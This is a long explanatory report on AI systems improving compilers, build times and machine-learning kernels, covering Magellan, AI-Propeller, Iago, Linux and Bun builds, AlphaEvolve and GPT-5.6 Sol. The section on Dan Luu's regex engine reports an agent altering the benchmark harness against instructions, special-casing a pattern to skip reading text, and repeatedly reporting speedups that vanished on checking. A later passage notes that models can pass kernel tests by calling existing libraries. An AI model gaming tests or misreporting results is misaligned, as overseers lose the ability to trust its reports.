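Magellan's other results are more preliminary. When a program needs more values at once than the processor has registers, the compiler must keep some of them in memory, which is slower. LLVM goes through the values in order of priority, which it sets with an elaborate rule. Magellan's best replacement gives every value the same priority. A large search workload ran only 0.15% slower with this replacement than with LLVM's rule, which suggests that the elaborate rule made little difference to that program's speed.

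Chen and colleagues also tried Magellan on two problems from XLA, Google's machine-learning compiler. A model's network of operations usually has many equivalent forms, and the compiler should choose the one that needs the least computation. Magellan's rule for choosing did 7% better than hand-written ones, though this result comes from a formula's estimates of the computation, not from running the models.

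The other problem was how to divide a model among many chips. Google had made it a contest, with five public example problems and 20 hidden ones for scoring. After a week of search, Magellan did about as well as the best entries. According to the October talk, it ranked fourth among 20 teams at that point. The results show that the method can get close to expert work on machine-learning compilers with little preparation. But nobody had yet tested these rules inside the complete compiler, so the results don't show whether any AI model would train or run faster.

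### Moving related code closer together

A processor loads instructions into its cache in blocks, so a program runs faster if code that runs in sequence is also stored close together. Google's Propeller tool rearranges a finished program this way, using a record of which code runs most. It puts the frequently used parts of functions near one another and the rarely used parts elsewhere.

Propeller normally keeps the busy part of each function in one piece. Mixing pieces of different functions could bring related code even closer together, but the number of possible arrangements is enormous. One Google application has about 1.4 million functions containing about 40 million basic blocks (runs of instructions with no jumps in or out of the middle). In *AI-PROPELLER*, Ananda, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used Magellan to look for a rule that could choose an arrangement at this scale.

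In clang, for example, a function that looks up names calls another function twice. The two functions are about 24 megabytes apart in the ordinary program. Propeller brings them to within 25 kilobytes, and the new rule puts the relevant pieces 0.2 kilobytes apart. The new rule split about 5,000 of clang's roughly 15,000 busy functions into more than two pieces, and one into 57.

The search ran for 2.7 days on a small part of clang, trying 1,200 combinations of settings and running each candidate program ten times. Most of the changes it found were new values for three numbers in the rule. The rule builds sequences of blocks, and one number sets the length beyond which it no longer tries to split a sequence to insert other blocks. The other two set how far apart two blocks can be, forwards and backwards, before the rule ignores the connection between them. The AI also changed the order in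 which Propeller places the finished sequences, because the old order made sense only within a single function.

| Setting | Existing rule | Evolved for clang | Tuned for Google Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence the rule may split | 0 | 213 | 53 |
| Forward distance, in bytes | 1,024 | 3,059 | 2,074 |
| Backward distance, in bytes | 680 | 1,159 | 1,423 |

Derek's description of Magellan as parameter tuning fits this result much better than it fits the inlining rules. Still, Clang became 1.6% faster than with the best existing layout method, on top of the 7.3% that Propeller had already contributed. When Ananda and colleagues forced every function back into one piece, the gain shrank to about 0.3%, so roughly four-fifths of it came from mixing functions.

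They also fixed the processor's speed and switched off features that make timings vary, which reduced the variation between runs to 0.02–0.04%.

The clang rule also worked well on the databases LevelDB and Redis, but it did nothing for Google Search, which shows the limits of using a single rule for all programs. Vizier had to find separate numbers for Search, and those made it 0.23% faster than it was with the layout Google had been using in production. It is perhaps surprising that Vizier found any improvement, because Google's engineers had already optimised Search heavily.

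### Searching for optimisations that nobody has written

Magellan improves the choices a compiler makes among the optimisations it already has. A superoptimiser looks for new optimisations by taking a short sequence of instructions and searching for the best sequence that does the same thing.

*Souper* (2017) describes a superoptimiser for LLVM that works without AI. It generates possible replacements and uses a logic solver to check whether each one is correct. Developers have added some of the replacements it found to LLVM by hand. But the number of candidates grows very rapidly as sequences get longer. On SQLite, which has about 54,000 lines of code, Souper takes around 24 hours on 128 processor cores.

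*Iago*, by Mukherjee and Regehr, replaces most of this enumeration with a language model, which suggests a few plausible candidates. The model often makes mistakes, and much of Iago's design deals with them. If a suggestion isn't valid IR, Iago sends the error message back to the model. Iago also repairs some common errors itself, such as defining the same value twice. A program called Alive2 then checks whether the suggestion always gives the same result as the original code.

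Mukherjee and Regehr first tried telling the model which input had exposed a wrong answer, but this did not work at all. Simply asking it to try again worked somewhat better. It helped more to keep the structure of a wrong answer, replace its constants with blanks, and have a solver look for numbers that make the answer correct. The model then has to get only the structure right. If it suggests adding 1 where the right answer is to add 2, for example, the solver can fill in the 2.

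Iago found 7.4% fewer optimisations than Souper, but 35.7% of its results were new, and they tended to be more complex. It found improvements in gzip, a compression program about 30 years old, and shrank it by as much as Souper did. The two tools work best together because each finds optimisations that the other misses.

A correct replacement may still not be worth adding to a compiler. For whole numbers x from 0 to 31, subtracting x from 31 gives the same result as flipping the last five binary digits of x. If x is 5, 00101 becomes 11010, which is 26. A RISC-V processor can do the flip in one instruction, but an x86 processor needs two. A replacement can also conflict with LLVM's existing rules. If one rule turns A into B and another turns B back into A, the compiler may never finish.

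The new rule should also cover more than the code that led to its discovery, because nearly every optimisation applies more broadly than the example in which someone found it, as *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018) points out. In *Understanding Agent-Based Patching of Compiler Missed Optimizations*, Guan, Wang and Li (2026) tested whether agents can generalise in this way. They collected 43 cases in which LLVM had missed an optimisation and a developer had later added it. For example, a report of a missed optimisation might note that LLVM could replace "take the larger of a and 10, then subtract 10" with a single operation that subtracts 10 and stops at zero. If a is 13, both versions give 3, and if a is 4, both give 0. The replacement doesn't depend on the number 10, so a good patch should cover other constants too.

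Each agent received the original report and LLVM's source code but not the developer's solution. Guan and colleagues then compared the agent's patch with the developer's, using hidden tests and automatically generated programs. The agents, which included one based on GPT-5.5, often fixed the reported example, but many of their patches covered only some of the cases the developer's did, though some covered more. Telling the agents to generalise helped little and sometimes made the results worse, but showing them how LLVM developers had solved earlier cases helped. These findings, current as of July 2026, suggest that finding optimisations is getting easier more quickly than turning them into good compiler rules.

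### What has reached LLVM

Magellan's rules are ordinary C++, so in principle LLVM could adopt them like any other contribution. As a first step, *Add EvolutionInlineAdvisor* (Chen, 2025) proposed an inlining mode where users could insert an AI-evolved rule. The proposal didn't include such a rule, and by default the new mode inlined almost nothing.

LLVM does not appear to have accepted Magellan's evolved inlining rule. The development source for version 24 has three built-in inlining modes, one for the hand-written rules and two for neural networks, but none for evolved rules. Users can load an inlining method as a plug-in, so a company can use an evolved rule without LLVM's agreement. The hand-written rules remain the default, and most people who use clang or Rust get no benefit from Magellan.

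### How much room is left

In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting roughly estimated how quickly advances in compilers make programs faster. *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) explains his reasoning. Suppose that switching on all of a compiler's optimisations makes a program four times as fast, and that those optimisations represent 36 years of research. That is two doublings in 36 years, or one every 18 years, which works out to about 4% a year. Hardware at the time was improving by about 60% a year. Proebsting suggested that researchers might do more good by making programmers more productive.

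Scott tested the estimate with a standard set of benchmark programs. Optimisation made ordinary programs 3.3 times as fast on average and scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. He calculated that these gains amounted to 2.8% and 4.9% a year over 45 years of research. Scott acknowledges that the test misses part of the progress, because even with optimisation switched off, a modern compiler uses techniques that the earliest compilers lacked.

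Comparing an old compiler with a new one avoids this problem. A 2022 blog post with the same title as Scott's paper, *On Proebsting's Law*, compared LLVM 2.7 from 2010 with LLVM 11 from 2020. According to Proebsting's law, the newer compiler's programs should have been about 50% faster. Most were only 10 to 20% faster, or 1 to 2% a year, and optimised builds took about twice as long to compile. The test used a single graphics library that its author had carefully tuned by hand, so less polished code might have gained more.

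By that measure, Magellan's 0.61% equals roughly four to seven months of normal compiler progress, and AI-Propeller's 1.6% equals about a year. Google's searches took days. If AI could keep finding gains of this size in other parts of the compiler, progress would be much faster than in the past. But the comparison favors the AI, because each gain was measured on clang, the same program the search had tuned for, while a new LLVM release has to help everyone's programs. It is also unclear how often similar gains can be found, since the register allocation result suggests that some compiler decisions have almost no room for improvement.

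After AI-Propeller rearranged clang, the processor still spent 39% of its cycles waiting for instructions, down from 45%, so there is more waste to remove. But reducing these waits doesn't always increase the useful work done per cycle. In Redis, the share of cycles spent waiting fell from 49% to 34% without any such increase.

Tuning the compiler separately for each program gives much larger gains. *ECCO* (2026) describes a system in which a language model suggests promising groups of passes and a conventional search then refines them. Programs compiled this way needed 24.44% fewer processor cycles than with LLVM's `-O3`, averaged over seven sets of benchmarks. AI added little to this gain, since a conventional search called CFAST reached 23.70%. Language models without a search reached only about 16%, even with the best of 32 attempts.

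A model can also change the program itself. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026) gives the example of a loop that counts the ones in a number's binary form. The model recognised this purpose and replaced the loop with a single built-in operation, which LLVM had failed to do. LLVM then made the processor perform four of these operations at once, which the model had not done.

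None of these per-program gains would apply to everything a company runs. ECCO's benchmarks include many small programs, and `-O3` alone is an easier baseline than Google's, which already included profile-guided and link-time optimisation. Someone also has to tune each program and test the result, which makes sense mainly for programs that use a lot of computing power. *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome*, a post on Regehr's blog, argues that compiler work pays off very well because companies spend so much on hardware and on programmers' time to make code run faster. If a company ran one program on a hypothetical 100,000 servers, the 0.23% that Google gained on Search would free about 230 of them.

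## Can AI make compilers and build tools themselves run faster?

Shortening the wait for a build usually takes a different kind of work from Google's tuning of inlining and code layout.

### Where the time goes

In C++ projects, the compiler's front end usually takes longer than its optimiser. The forum post *I did some checking with clang -ftime-trace* reports that the front end took 50–60% of compile time and IR optimisation 20–30%, though in a few files optimisation took half. C++ files begin by including other files, often megabytes of text, which the compiler parses again for every source file that includes them. C++ code also relies on templates, from which the compiler generates a separate version of a function for each type of data.

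The standard remedy for repeated parsing is caching, or saving results for reuse. A precompiled header, for example, stores the parsed form of commonly included files. Alexis Engelke, one of the TPDE back end's researchers, proposed adding precompiled headers to LLVM's own build. They cut the build time on Engelke's machine from 139 seconds to 86, according to LLVM Weekly's *#627, January 5th 2026* (2026). Even with precompiled headers, the front end took 47% of the compiler's time and the optimiser 32%, according to laptop timings in Engelke's *Use pre-compiled headers to speed up LLVM build* (2025). Inlining alone took 8%, across 2.9 million runs of the inliner.

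Some of the delay in a build comes from outside the compiler. Rogers (2026), in *perf build*, sped up the build of perf, Linux's tool for measuring performance. Even with nothing to recompile, this build took 11.5 seconds, partly because it rechecked which features were available and launched thousands of small programs to get results it already had. Removing this repeated work cut the time to 1.7 seconds. A build from scratch on 28 cores fell from 29 seconds to 16, mostly because jobs no longer waited needlessly for other jobs to finish. The processor's total work fell by only about 5%. Rogers doesn't mention using AI.

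Developers have other ways to shorten a build. With incremental compilation, the compiler tracks which parts of a program depend on one another and, after an edit, repeats only the affected work. With parallel code generation, it splits the program into pieces for different cores to process. The Rust compiler does this, and it has to predict how long each piece will take so that one core doesn't get a much longer job than the others. In *How to speed up the Rust compiler in August 2023*, Nethercote (2023) reports spending a lot of time trying to improve this step, without much success.

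Test builds can also skip most optimisation, but this speeds up LLVM less than one might expect because it was designed to optimise. An LLVM developer answering the forum question *If LLVM is so slow is anything being done about it?* says unoptimised builds are probably LLVM's weakest area, since they have all the overhead of its machinery and none of the benefit.

### How quickly people make compilers faster

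Mature compilers speed up slowly. Nethercote (2025) reports in *How to speed up the Rust compiler in December 2025* that the average compile time in the Rust project's benchmarks fell by 3.19% between late May and the end of June 2025, and by another 2.65% from July to early December. Nethercote counts even this as a success, because new features and bug fixes tend to slow a compiler down without steady work on performance.

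Compilers are hard to speed up mainly because no single part takes most of the time. LLVM spreads its work over hundreds of analysis and optimisation passes, so even a large improvement to one of them usually barely changes the total. Red Hat's *How single iteration InstCombine improves LLVM compile time* (2023) says that most changes in LLVM's compile time come from many small steps of around 0.1%. It also describes a rare exception, a change to one pass that cut compile time by about 4%.

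These steps add up. *Faster Compilation in LLVM 20 and Beyond* (Engelke, 2025) reports that LLVM's back end took 18% less time in version 20 than in version 18 on x86 processors, and 13% less on ARM. *Making the Clang AST Leaner and Faster* (Izvekov, 2025) describes a change to clang's front end that made the tree representing a program's types smaller and quicker to create, so code with many templates compiles noticeably faster.

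Much larger gains are possible when a team redesigns its compiler. Zig's developers spent years making builds faster and wrote their own back ends so that test builds no longer needed LLVM. *Zig Builds Are Getting Faster* (Hashimoto, 2025) reports that when the terminal program Ghostty moved from Zig 0.14 to 0.15, the time to compile its build script fell from 7.2 seconds to 1.7. Zig bans AI-written contributions, so this fourfold gain is a fair measure of what people can do without AI.

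### An AI-assisted speedup for Linux

The clearest AI-assisted gain in build time comes from the Linux kernel. Lorenzo Stoakes, a developer at Arm, used a language model to find steps in the kernel's build that ran on only one core and to suggest ways to speed them up. Linux Magazine's *AI Fixes Linux Bottlenecks Using “Hideous” Code* reports that a full build with nearly every driver included became up to 36% faster, a rebuild after an edit up to about 70% faster, and a rebuild with no changes up to about 90% faster.

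The patches change the scripts and small tools around the compiler, such as the one that builds the kernel's table of function names, so that more of their work runs in parallel. They don't change the compiler itself.

The gain depends heavily on the machine. Phoronix's *Linux Kernel Build Times Ready To Be Significantly Reduced With Latest Patches* reports that a full build with clang was only about 10% faster on an Apple M2, though rebuilds after an edit were 45 to 55% faster. Tom's Hardware's *Linux enthusiasts see 10-second kernel compilation times on the horizon* reports that on a 128-core machine, the patches cut a build of the default kernel from 22 seconds to 15, and the much larger build with nearly all drivers from 169 seconds to 134.

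A calculation with invented numbers shows why more cores make such a difference. Suppose a build has 640 seconds of compiling, which any number of cores can share, and 6 seconds of work that only one core can do. On 8 cores it takes 80 + 6 = 86 seconds, and removing the single-core work saves 7%. On 128 cores it takes 5 + 6 = 11 seconds, and removing the same work saves more than half. Companies that run many agents on large servers are therefore likely to gain more from such fixes than a programmer with a laptop.

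Stoakes called much of the model's code "hideous" and had to audit and rewrite a lot of it before submitting the patches. Still, the bottlenecks the model found were real, and other people's tests confirmed the gains. Linux began merging the patches in version 7.4, according to NewsBreak's *Linux 7.4's Build Time Performance From Optimizations But Also Larger Codebase*.

Such work can be hard to finish. At the start of 2022, a developer posted about 2,300 patches to untangle the files that the kernel's source code includes. Only some had reached Linux when Phoronix's *Fast Kernel Headers Work Restarted For Linux* described a new effort to revive the project. By comparison, the third version of Stoakes's series had 20 patches. The two projects targeted different sources of build time, so this doesn't directly compare people with AI, but fixes for a few well-chosen bottlenecks are much easier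 to review than thousands of small edits.

### Bun's faster Zig compiler

Before Bun moved to Rust, its team maintained its own version of the Zig compiler. In April 2026 the team said this version now compiled Bun four times as fast. The build took about 20 seconds, which implies it took roughly 80 before.

The Bun developer alii (2026) explains the design in *shard sema and codegen*. Zig previously put the whole program into a single unit for LLVM to process. The new version splits the program into several units, using each function's full name to decide where it goes. Separate threads optimise the units and turn them into object files, which the linker joins. It also lets several threads do semantic analysis at once, the stage where the compiler works out types and checks that the code makes sense. The team merged the change two days after alii opened it for review.

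The description of the change doesn't make clear how much of this AI wrote, although the change makes Git ignore a folder that Claude Code uses. Better evidence comes from Willison (2026), who quotes Bun's team as saying it had no plans to offer the work to the Zig project because Zig has "a strict ban on LLM-authored contributions". That implies that a model wrote at least a substantial part of the work.

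A member of Zig's core team replied in the forum thread *Bun's Zig fork got 4x faster compilation times* that Zig's developers would not have wanted the change even if people had written all of it. Parallel semantic analysis had been a goal for years, but in the version of Zig that Bun used, whether code compiled or produced an error could depend on the order in which the compiler looked at types and declarations. That order is fixed with a single thread but can vary with several, so the same code might compile on one attempt and fail on the next. Zig's developers were changing the language to remove this problem, and Bun's version didn't include those changes.

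This argument is a convincing reason to keep the change out of a widely used compiler. It doesn't show that the change caused Bun serious trouble, since the reply gives no count of failed builds. But alii's own notes support the general concern, because they describe several hidden bugs that appeared only once multiple threads did the analysis.

The same contributor objected that splitting the work for LLVM can help only so much, because LLVM itself remains slow. Splitting can also make the generated code worse, since LLVM can optimise across units only with link-time optimisation, which takes extra time, as a later exchange in the same thread points out. The contributor preferred Zig's own approach and timed it on the Zig compiler:

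| Way of building the Zig compiler | Time |
|---|---|
| From scratch, with LLVM | 2 minutes |
| From scratch, with Zig's own back end | 31 seconds |
| After a small edit, with incremental compilation | 0.17–0.37 seconds |

Zig's own back end therefore gave the same fourfold speedup, and incremental compilation made small rebuilds more than 300 times as fast. These were test builds on an x86 processor, and Zig's back end for ARM was not yet stable.

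Bun's code could have benefited too. In July, a developer described *Buz* (2026), an unfinished version of Bun based on its last code before the move to Rust. It uses a nearly unmodified recent version of Zig and rebuilds in under a second after an edit. The developer relies heavily on language models, so AI contributed to this gain, but the speed comes mainly from a feature that Zig's developers built.

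Bun's team got its fourfold gain quickly and didn't have to persuade anyone else to accept it, while the Zig team took years to get a much larger one.

### A month on a regex engine

As a test in 2026, the programmer Dan Luu had an agent optimise a regex engine for a long time with almost no supervision. A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes text to search for, such as `colou?r`, which matches both "color" and "colour". The engine works much like a small compiler because it translates the pattern into a form it can run quickly over a lot of text.

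In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes how an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol built a regex engine called FRE. The agent ran in a loop for a month and measured its progress on rebar, a large public set of regex benchmarks. Luu told it not to overfit by using tricks that help only on the benchmark. After about two weeks, FRE was roughly as fast as Rust's regex library, which Luu considers the fastest general-purpose engine. After two more weeks, it appeared to be 1.4 times as fast.

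Luu then tested FRE on speed benchmarks that he had kept from the agent, taken from ripgrep, a popular tool for searching files. FRE was 10 times slower than Rust's library on the searches it finished, and others took so long that he gave up waiting.

Luu next told the agent that he was also judging it on a holdout set of tests, which he didn't show it. FRE improved until it was 2.4 times slower than Rust's library overall, or 4 times slower on the tests he thought mattered most. Telling the agent about the holdout worked much better than telling it not to overfit. That may be because a hidden test gives the agent a definite goal, but Luu isn't sure this would work as well elsewhere.

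The original result on rebar was also wrong. Despite its instructions, the agent had changed how the benchmark called FRE, in a way that allowed extra optimisations. When Luu undid this, FRE was 1.5 times slower than Rust's library. The agent worked for a few more hours and reported that FRE was 1.28 times as fast. Luu looked for another minute and found more cheating. For one pattern, FRE returned the number of matches without reading the text. With those problems fixed, it was 1.4 times slower. After another night the agent reported that it was 1.5 times as fast, and Luu stopped there.

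Luu wrote this up quickly and warns that his figures may contain more mistakes. The agent's reported gains repeatedly disappeared when someone checked them, and that pattern matters more than the exact ratios. Even so, an engine at most a few times slower than the best is a strong result for a few minutes of typing. Google's searches with Magellan also risked overfitting, but the model there could change only one rule in a finished compiler, while Luu's agent could change everything, including the test.

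More supervision can produce a more useful tool. Aftandilian and colleagues at Google estimated that a new regex library they wanted would take two engineer-years, and never built it. Aftandilian later used agents to write one, called SafeRE. He broke the work into tasks, reviewed the code and corrected the agents as they went.

### Optimising for one user

Luu then used FRE on a problem of his own. His coding agent, Codex, searches files with ripgrep, and some of these searches are very slow. Over about a month on one laptop, the slowest 1% took almost a minute or more, and the longest took nearly two hours. A search like that can take an agent longer than many builds.

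FRE can compile a pattern to machine code, but this may take several seconds. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu had an agent modify ripgrep to start searching immediately with its normal engine while it compiles the pattern in another thread, then switch to the compiled version when it is ready. Short searches get a little slower because the compiler occupies a thread. A few very simple long searches became 2 to 4 times as fast, but the gain was about 7% on a representative set of searches that the agent hadn't tuned for.

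FRE's ordinary engine had been slower than Rust's on general benchmarks. In a separate experiment, an agent tuned it to a sample of Luu's past searches. On a later set of searches, the tuned engine was 2% faster than standard ripgrep, and it was still improving when Luu wrote.

Neither gain is large, but Luu argues that agents can make more small gains worth pursuing. When he worked on search engines and processors, he would often see an optimisation that might save 2% and drop it because checking it would take days. An agent can now do most of that work after a few minutes of instructions. He estimates that the financial cost has fallen about a thousandfold, and the human time required has often fallen by more. Many optimisations that once made sense only for a company with thousands of servers could then be worthwhile for a single user.

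As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent spends an hour a day searching files. Cutting that time by 2% saves 72 seconds a day. If an engineer needed two eight-hour days to make the improvement, it would take more than two years to save as much time as the engineer spent. If the engineer could instead spend two minutes launching an agent to do the work, the improvement would save that much time within two days, though this leaves out the cost of running the model.

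Luu gives two other examples that support the claim about cost. He built an AI for the board game Azul that beats every other one he knows of by a wide margin. He thinks it wins mainly because agents wrote optimisations that would have been tedious to write by hand. His friend Jamie Brandon, a performance engineer, tried an optimisation test that Anthropic had used for hiring, and Claude then got a much better result than Brandon did.

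His evidence that tuning for one user brings large gains is weaker. He concedes that the obvious way to speed up repeated searches is to build an index, which would avoid reading most of the files. He also found that current models are poor at designing experiments, so a person still has to set up a sound benchmark. Anyone who runs a private version of a tool also has to keep it up to date, and his figure of two minutes doesn't include that work.

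Bun's modified Zig compiler is an example of the same tradeoff for a team. The change only had to work well enough for one project, so Bun's developers could accept risks that Zig's developers could not.

### Why the evidence on build time is thin

Researchers have tested AI much more carefully on improving the code compilers produce than on reducing build time. The Linux patches were timed on several machines, but there is little public record of what the model contributed, and Bun's fourfold figure comes from the team's own announcement. There may well be more AI-assisted work on build time than these cases suggest, because developers don't always say when they've used a model.

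This is partly because of what companies and compiler developers care about. Savings on servers are easy to measure in money, while faster builds save many people a few seconds at a time. The LLVM developer who answered the forum question said that compile time wasn't a priority for most contributors. When Alex Gaynor, an Anthropic employee, used Claude Code to help improve LLVM in 2025, he worked on the code LLVM generates rather than LLVM's own speed, adding a better way to do division that rounds up (Willison, 2025).

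Build time is also harder to improve by automated search. If most available gains are around 0.1%, a search has to measure very precisely to distinguish them from noise, and it has to find dozens of them before the total is noticeable. A bad inlining rule in Magellan couldn't make a program incorrect, but a compiler that runs its analysis in parallel could pass every test and then fail on the next build of the same code. The Linux build was easier to speed up because much of its delay came from separate steps that ran on one core, and a developer could time and fix each of them without changing the compiler.

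## Can AI speed up the code that trains and runs AI models?

Kernels are a better target for automated search than build time because an engineer can check a new kernel by comparing its output with a slower version's. Faster kernels also help AI more directly, since they save chip time on every training step and every answer a model gives.

### What makes a kernel fast

AI chips can do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch numbers from their main memory. They also have a small amount of much faster memory beside the arithmetic units. Much of the skill in writing a kernel is in fetching each number from main memory as few times as possible and using it as often as possible while it is in the faster memory.

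Suppose a kernel multiplies two matrices (grids of numbers), each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The result has a million entries, and each entry combines one row of the first matrix with one column of the second, which is 2,000 numbers. If the kernel fetched those numbers again for every entry, it would make 2 billion fetches.

Tiling avoids most of these fetches. The kernel divides the result into 100 square tiles, each 100 entries wide. For one tile, it loads a 100 × 100 block from each matrix, uses each of the 20,000 numbers 100 times, and then loads the next pair of blocks. Each tile takes ten pairs, or 200,000 fetches. All 100 tiles together take 20 million fetches, a hundredth as many as without tiling, for the same arithmetic.

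Fusing operations saves more memory transfers. After a multiplication, a model often applies a simple operation to the result, such as replacing every negative number with zero. A separate kernel would read the million results back from memory and write a million new ones. A fused kernel avoids those 2 million transfers by changing each number before writing it the first time.

Bigger tiles reduce the traffic further until they no longer fit in the fast memory. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip, and any other operations in the kernel. Google DeepMind describes two usual ways to choose it. Engineers can search by trial, but then researchers have to wait for a new search whenever a shape changes. Experts can instead write a heuristic that covers all shapes, which takes months.

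### AlphaEvolve at Google

AlphaEvolve, the evolutionary search behind Magellan, produced the first well-documented production gain in May 2025. Google DeepMind had it rewrite the heuristic that chooses tile sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. The engineers collected real matrix shapes from the kernel's users. AlphaEvolve used half of these shapes to time its candidate heuristics on TPUs, and the engineers held back the other half to test whether the result worked on new shapes.

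The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' heuristic, and Google DeepMind says this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days instead of months. It was fairly safe because the heuristic could change only the tile sizes, not the mathematical operation.

The two percentages imply that this kernel took up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that much. A company that wants a large gain has to speed up many kernels, along with the other work that leaves its chips idle.

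AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by 32%. Attention determines how much each token draws on the others. AlphaEvolve edited the intermediate representation that the XLA compiler had produced for the kernel. XLA had already optimised this code heavily, and its developers designed the representation for debugging, not editing. AlphaEvolve also made the steps just before and after the kernel 15% faster. It checked each change on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. The result covers one configuration of one model that Google serves on GPUs. Google DeepMind says the tiling heuristic went into production but doesn't say whether the attention kernel did.

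Another AlphaEvolve result affects Google's ordinary computing as well as its AI. Google's scheduler assigns each job to one of many machines. If a machine runs out of memory, it can't take more jobs, even when much of its processor is idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for ranking the machines. If a job would use a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is:

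−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The job goes to the machine with the highest score. If the job would use half of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory on one machine, that machine scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would use half of the free processor capacity but only an eighth of the free memory on another, that machine scores −(0.5 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 4) = −4.875. The first machine scores higher because the job would use up its processor capacity and memory evenly. Google's measurements after adopting the formula everywhere show that it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

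Google DeepMind's May 2026 review describes AlphaEvolve as a core part of its infrastructure. Engineers now use it regularly when designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, it found better cache replacement policies, which decide what to discard when a cache is full. This had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage for each request.

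The review gives no new figure for Gemini's training or serving, so the 1% from 2025 remains the only public number for how much AlphaEvolve has sped up Gemini. Two outside customers reported much larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up training and inference of its models about fourfold. Their original code probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's, which Google's specialists had been tuning for years.

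### GPT-5.6 Sol and its own serving costs

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) is the broadest account of a model improving the system that runs it, covering most of the path from a user's request to the model's answer.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, autonomously rewrote and optimised the company's production kernels. The model looked for calculations that could be done in advance, skipped or run in parallel. OpenAI says this work, together with broader kernel improvements from the same model, cut the total cost of serving by 20%. With that reduction, the same budget pays for 25% more answers.

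GPT-5.6 Sol also improved its own speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next several tokens and the main model checks all the predictions in one pass. If the main model accepts three predictions, that pass produces at least three tokens instead of the usual one. GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the size, structure and features of its draft model. It then started training the new version and dealt with hardware failures and unstable training as they came up. The new draft model increased the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%.

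OpenAI describes two further uses in which people seem to have been more involved. GPT-5.6 Sol helps the engineers analyse traffic, find overloaded or underused chips, and test new ways of distributing requests. It also helps them tune the serving settings for different kinds of work. A model stores intermediate results from the prompt in a key-value cache, or KV cache, which it reads and extends for every token it writes. A long document with a one-line answer puts a different load on the chips from a short question with a long answer. There were too many combinations of settings to test systematically, so engineers had relied on general rules. Codex can now generate and test settings for each case.

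People still did much of the work. OpenAI maintains Triton and Gluon, a related language that gives the programmer more control, and it trained GPT-5.6 specifically to write kernels in both. It also invested heavily in tools for checking the model's kernels. Separately, OpenAI made its agent software more efficient. One change, which OpenAI doesn't credit to the model, is that Codex now adds new material only at the end of the conversation, so the chips can reuse their earlier work on everything before it.

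OpenAI leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the 20%. It doesn't say which earlier system it compared with, how long the work took, or how much of the saving came from rewritten kernels. It also doesn't say how many of the model's kernels people rejected or repaired, how much computing power the model used, or what the same engineers would have achieved without it. It says better load balancing "dramatically reduced" costs but gives no number, and it's unclear whether the 15% from the draft model is part of the 20%. OpenAI was promoting the model, so it had reason to choose flattering comparisons. Still, the claim is more informative than a laboratory speedup on a single kernel, because it is specific and concerns the cost of a working service with a billion users.

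Meta appears to have had similar success. According to maderix, in *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*, the company put an agent system called KernelEvolve into production in April 2026. It let Meta's advertising models handle 60% more requests on NVIDIA GPUs and increased training speed on Meta's own chips by more than 25%. It also develops kernels in hours instead of the weeks engineers had needed.

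### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic runs the same optimisation test before each model release. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average speedup rose from about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

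Anthropic warns that these numbers don't mean Claude can make its real training 52 times as fast. The multiple depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains. Suppose a careless program takes 100 minutes and an expert's version takes 10. If an agent writes a version that takes 8 minutes, it is 12.5 times as fast as the careless program but only 1.25 times as fast as the expert's. Gemini's kernels and OpenAI's serving code were already closer to the expert's version, which is why gains there are measured in percentages rather than multiples.

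The comparison between models is more useful, because every model starts from the same code. Mythos Preview's programs ran about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's. The comparison with people is less clear, because Anthropic's figure for a person is based on a working day at most, and an expert with several weeks might achieve far more than a 4-fold speedup. Anthropic has also released stronger models since April, so the 52-fold speedup probably understates what Claude can now do on this test.

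### Independent benchmarks

Public kernel benchmarks have also had weak starting points. In the best-known one, KernelBench, models must write GPU kernels that beat the standard PyTorch version. KernelBench has 250 problems, made up of 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete model architectures, according to *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a retest of seven models. KernelEvolve gave correct answers to all 250, according to maderix, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish strong systems by how reliably they write correct kernels.

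*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) points out that a model can also learn to pass speed tests against PyTorch by calling an existing optimised library instead of writing a kernel.

NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench also measures how close a kernel comes to the fastest time the hardware allows. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes its 235 problems, drawn from 124 real models. For each problem, NVIDIA publishes the time of an optimised PyTorch version and a theoretical minimum for a B200, one of its recent chips. A kernel that reached the minimum would be about 10 times as fast as the PyTorch version on single and fused operations, and about 38 times as fast on problems with quantization, which stores numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time. A kernel five times as fast as the PyTorch version on a single operation may therefore still take twice the minimum time. Real kernels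 are unlikely to reach the minimum, but these figures suggest that even optimised PyTorch code could be made much faster.

In a stricter test, AI-written kernels can now beat those that specialists write and maintain, but not on every input or every chip. *JustGoal* (2026) reports that AI-written kernels beat expert kernels from open-source libraries in tests on 11 operations and 42 input shapes. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), agents wrote attention kernels that competed with FlashAttention-4, a leading version by human experts. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, the agents' kernel was 1.08 to 1.37 times as fast on average, excluding a group of cases in which FlashAttention-4 is unusually slow. On the older Hopper chips, it was slower in several cases, running at 0.34 to 0.79 times the speed of the kernel it was compared with.

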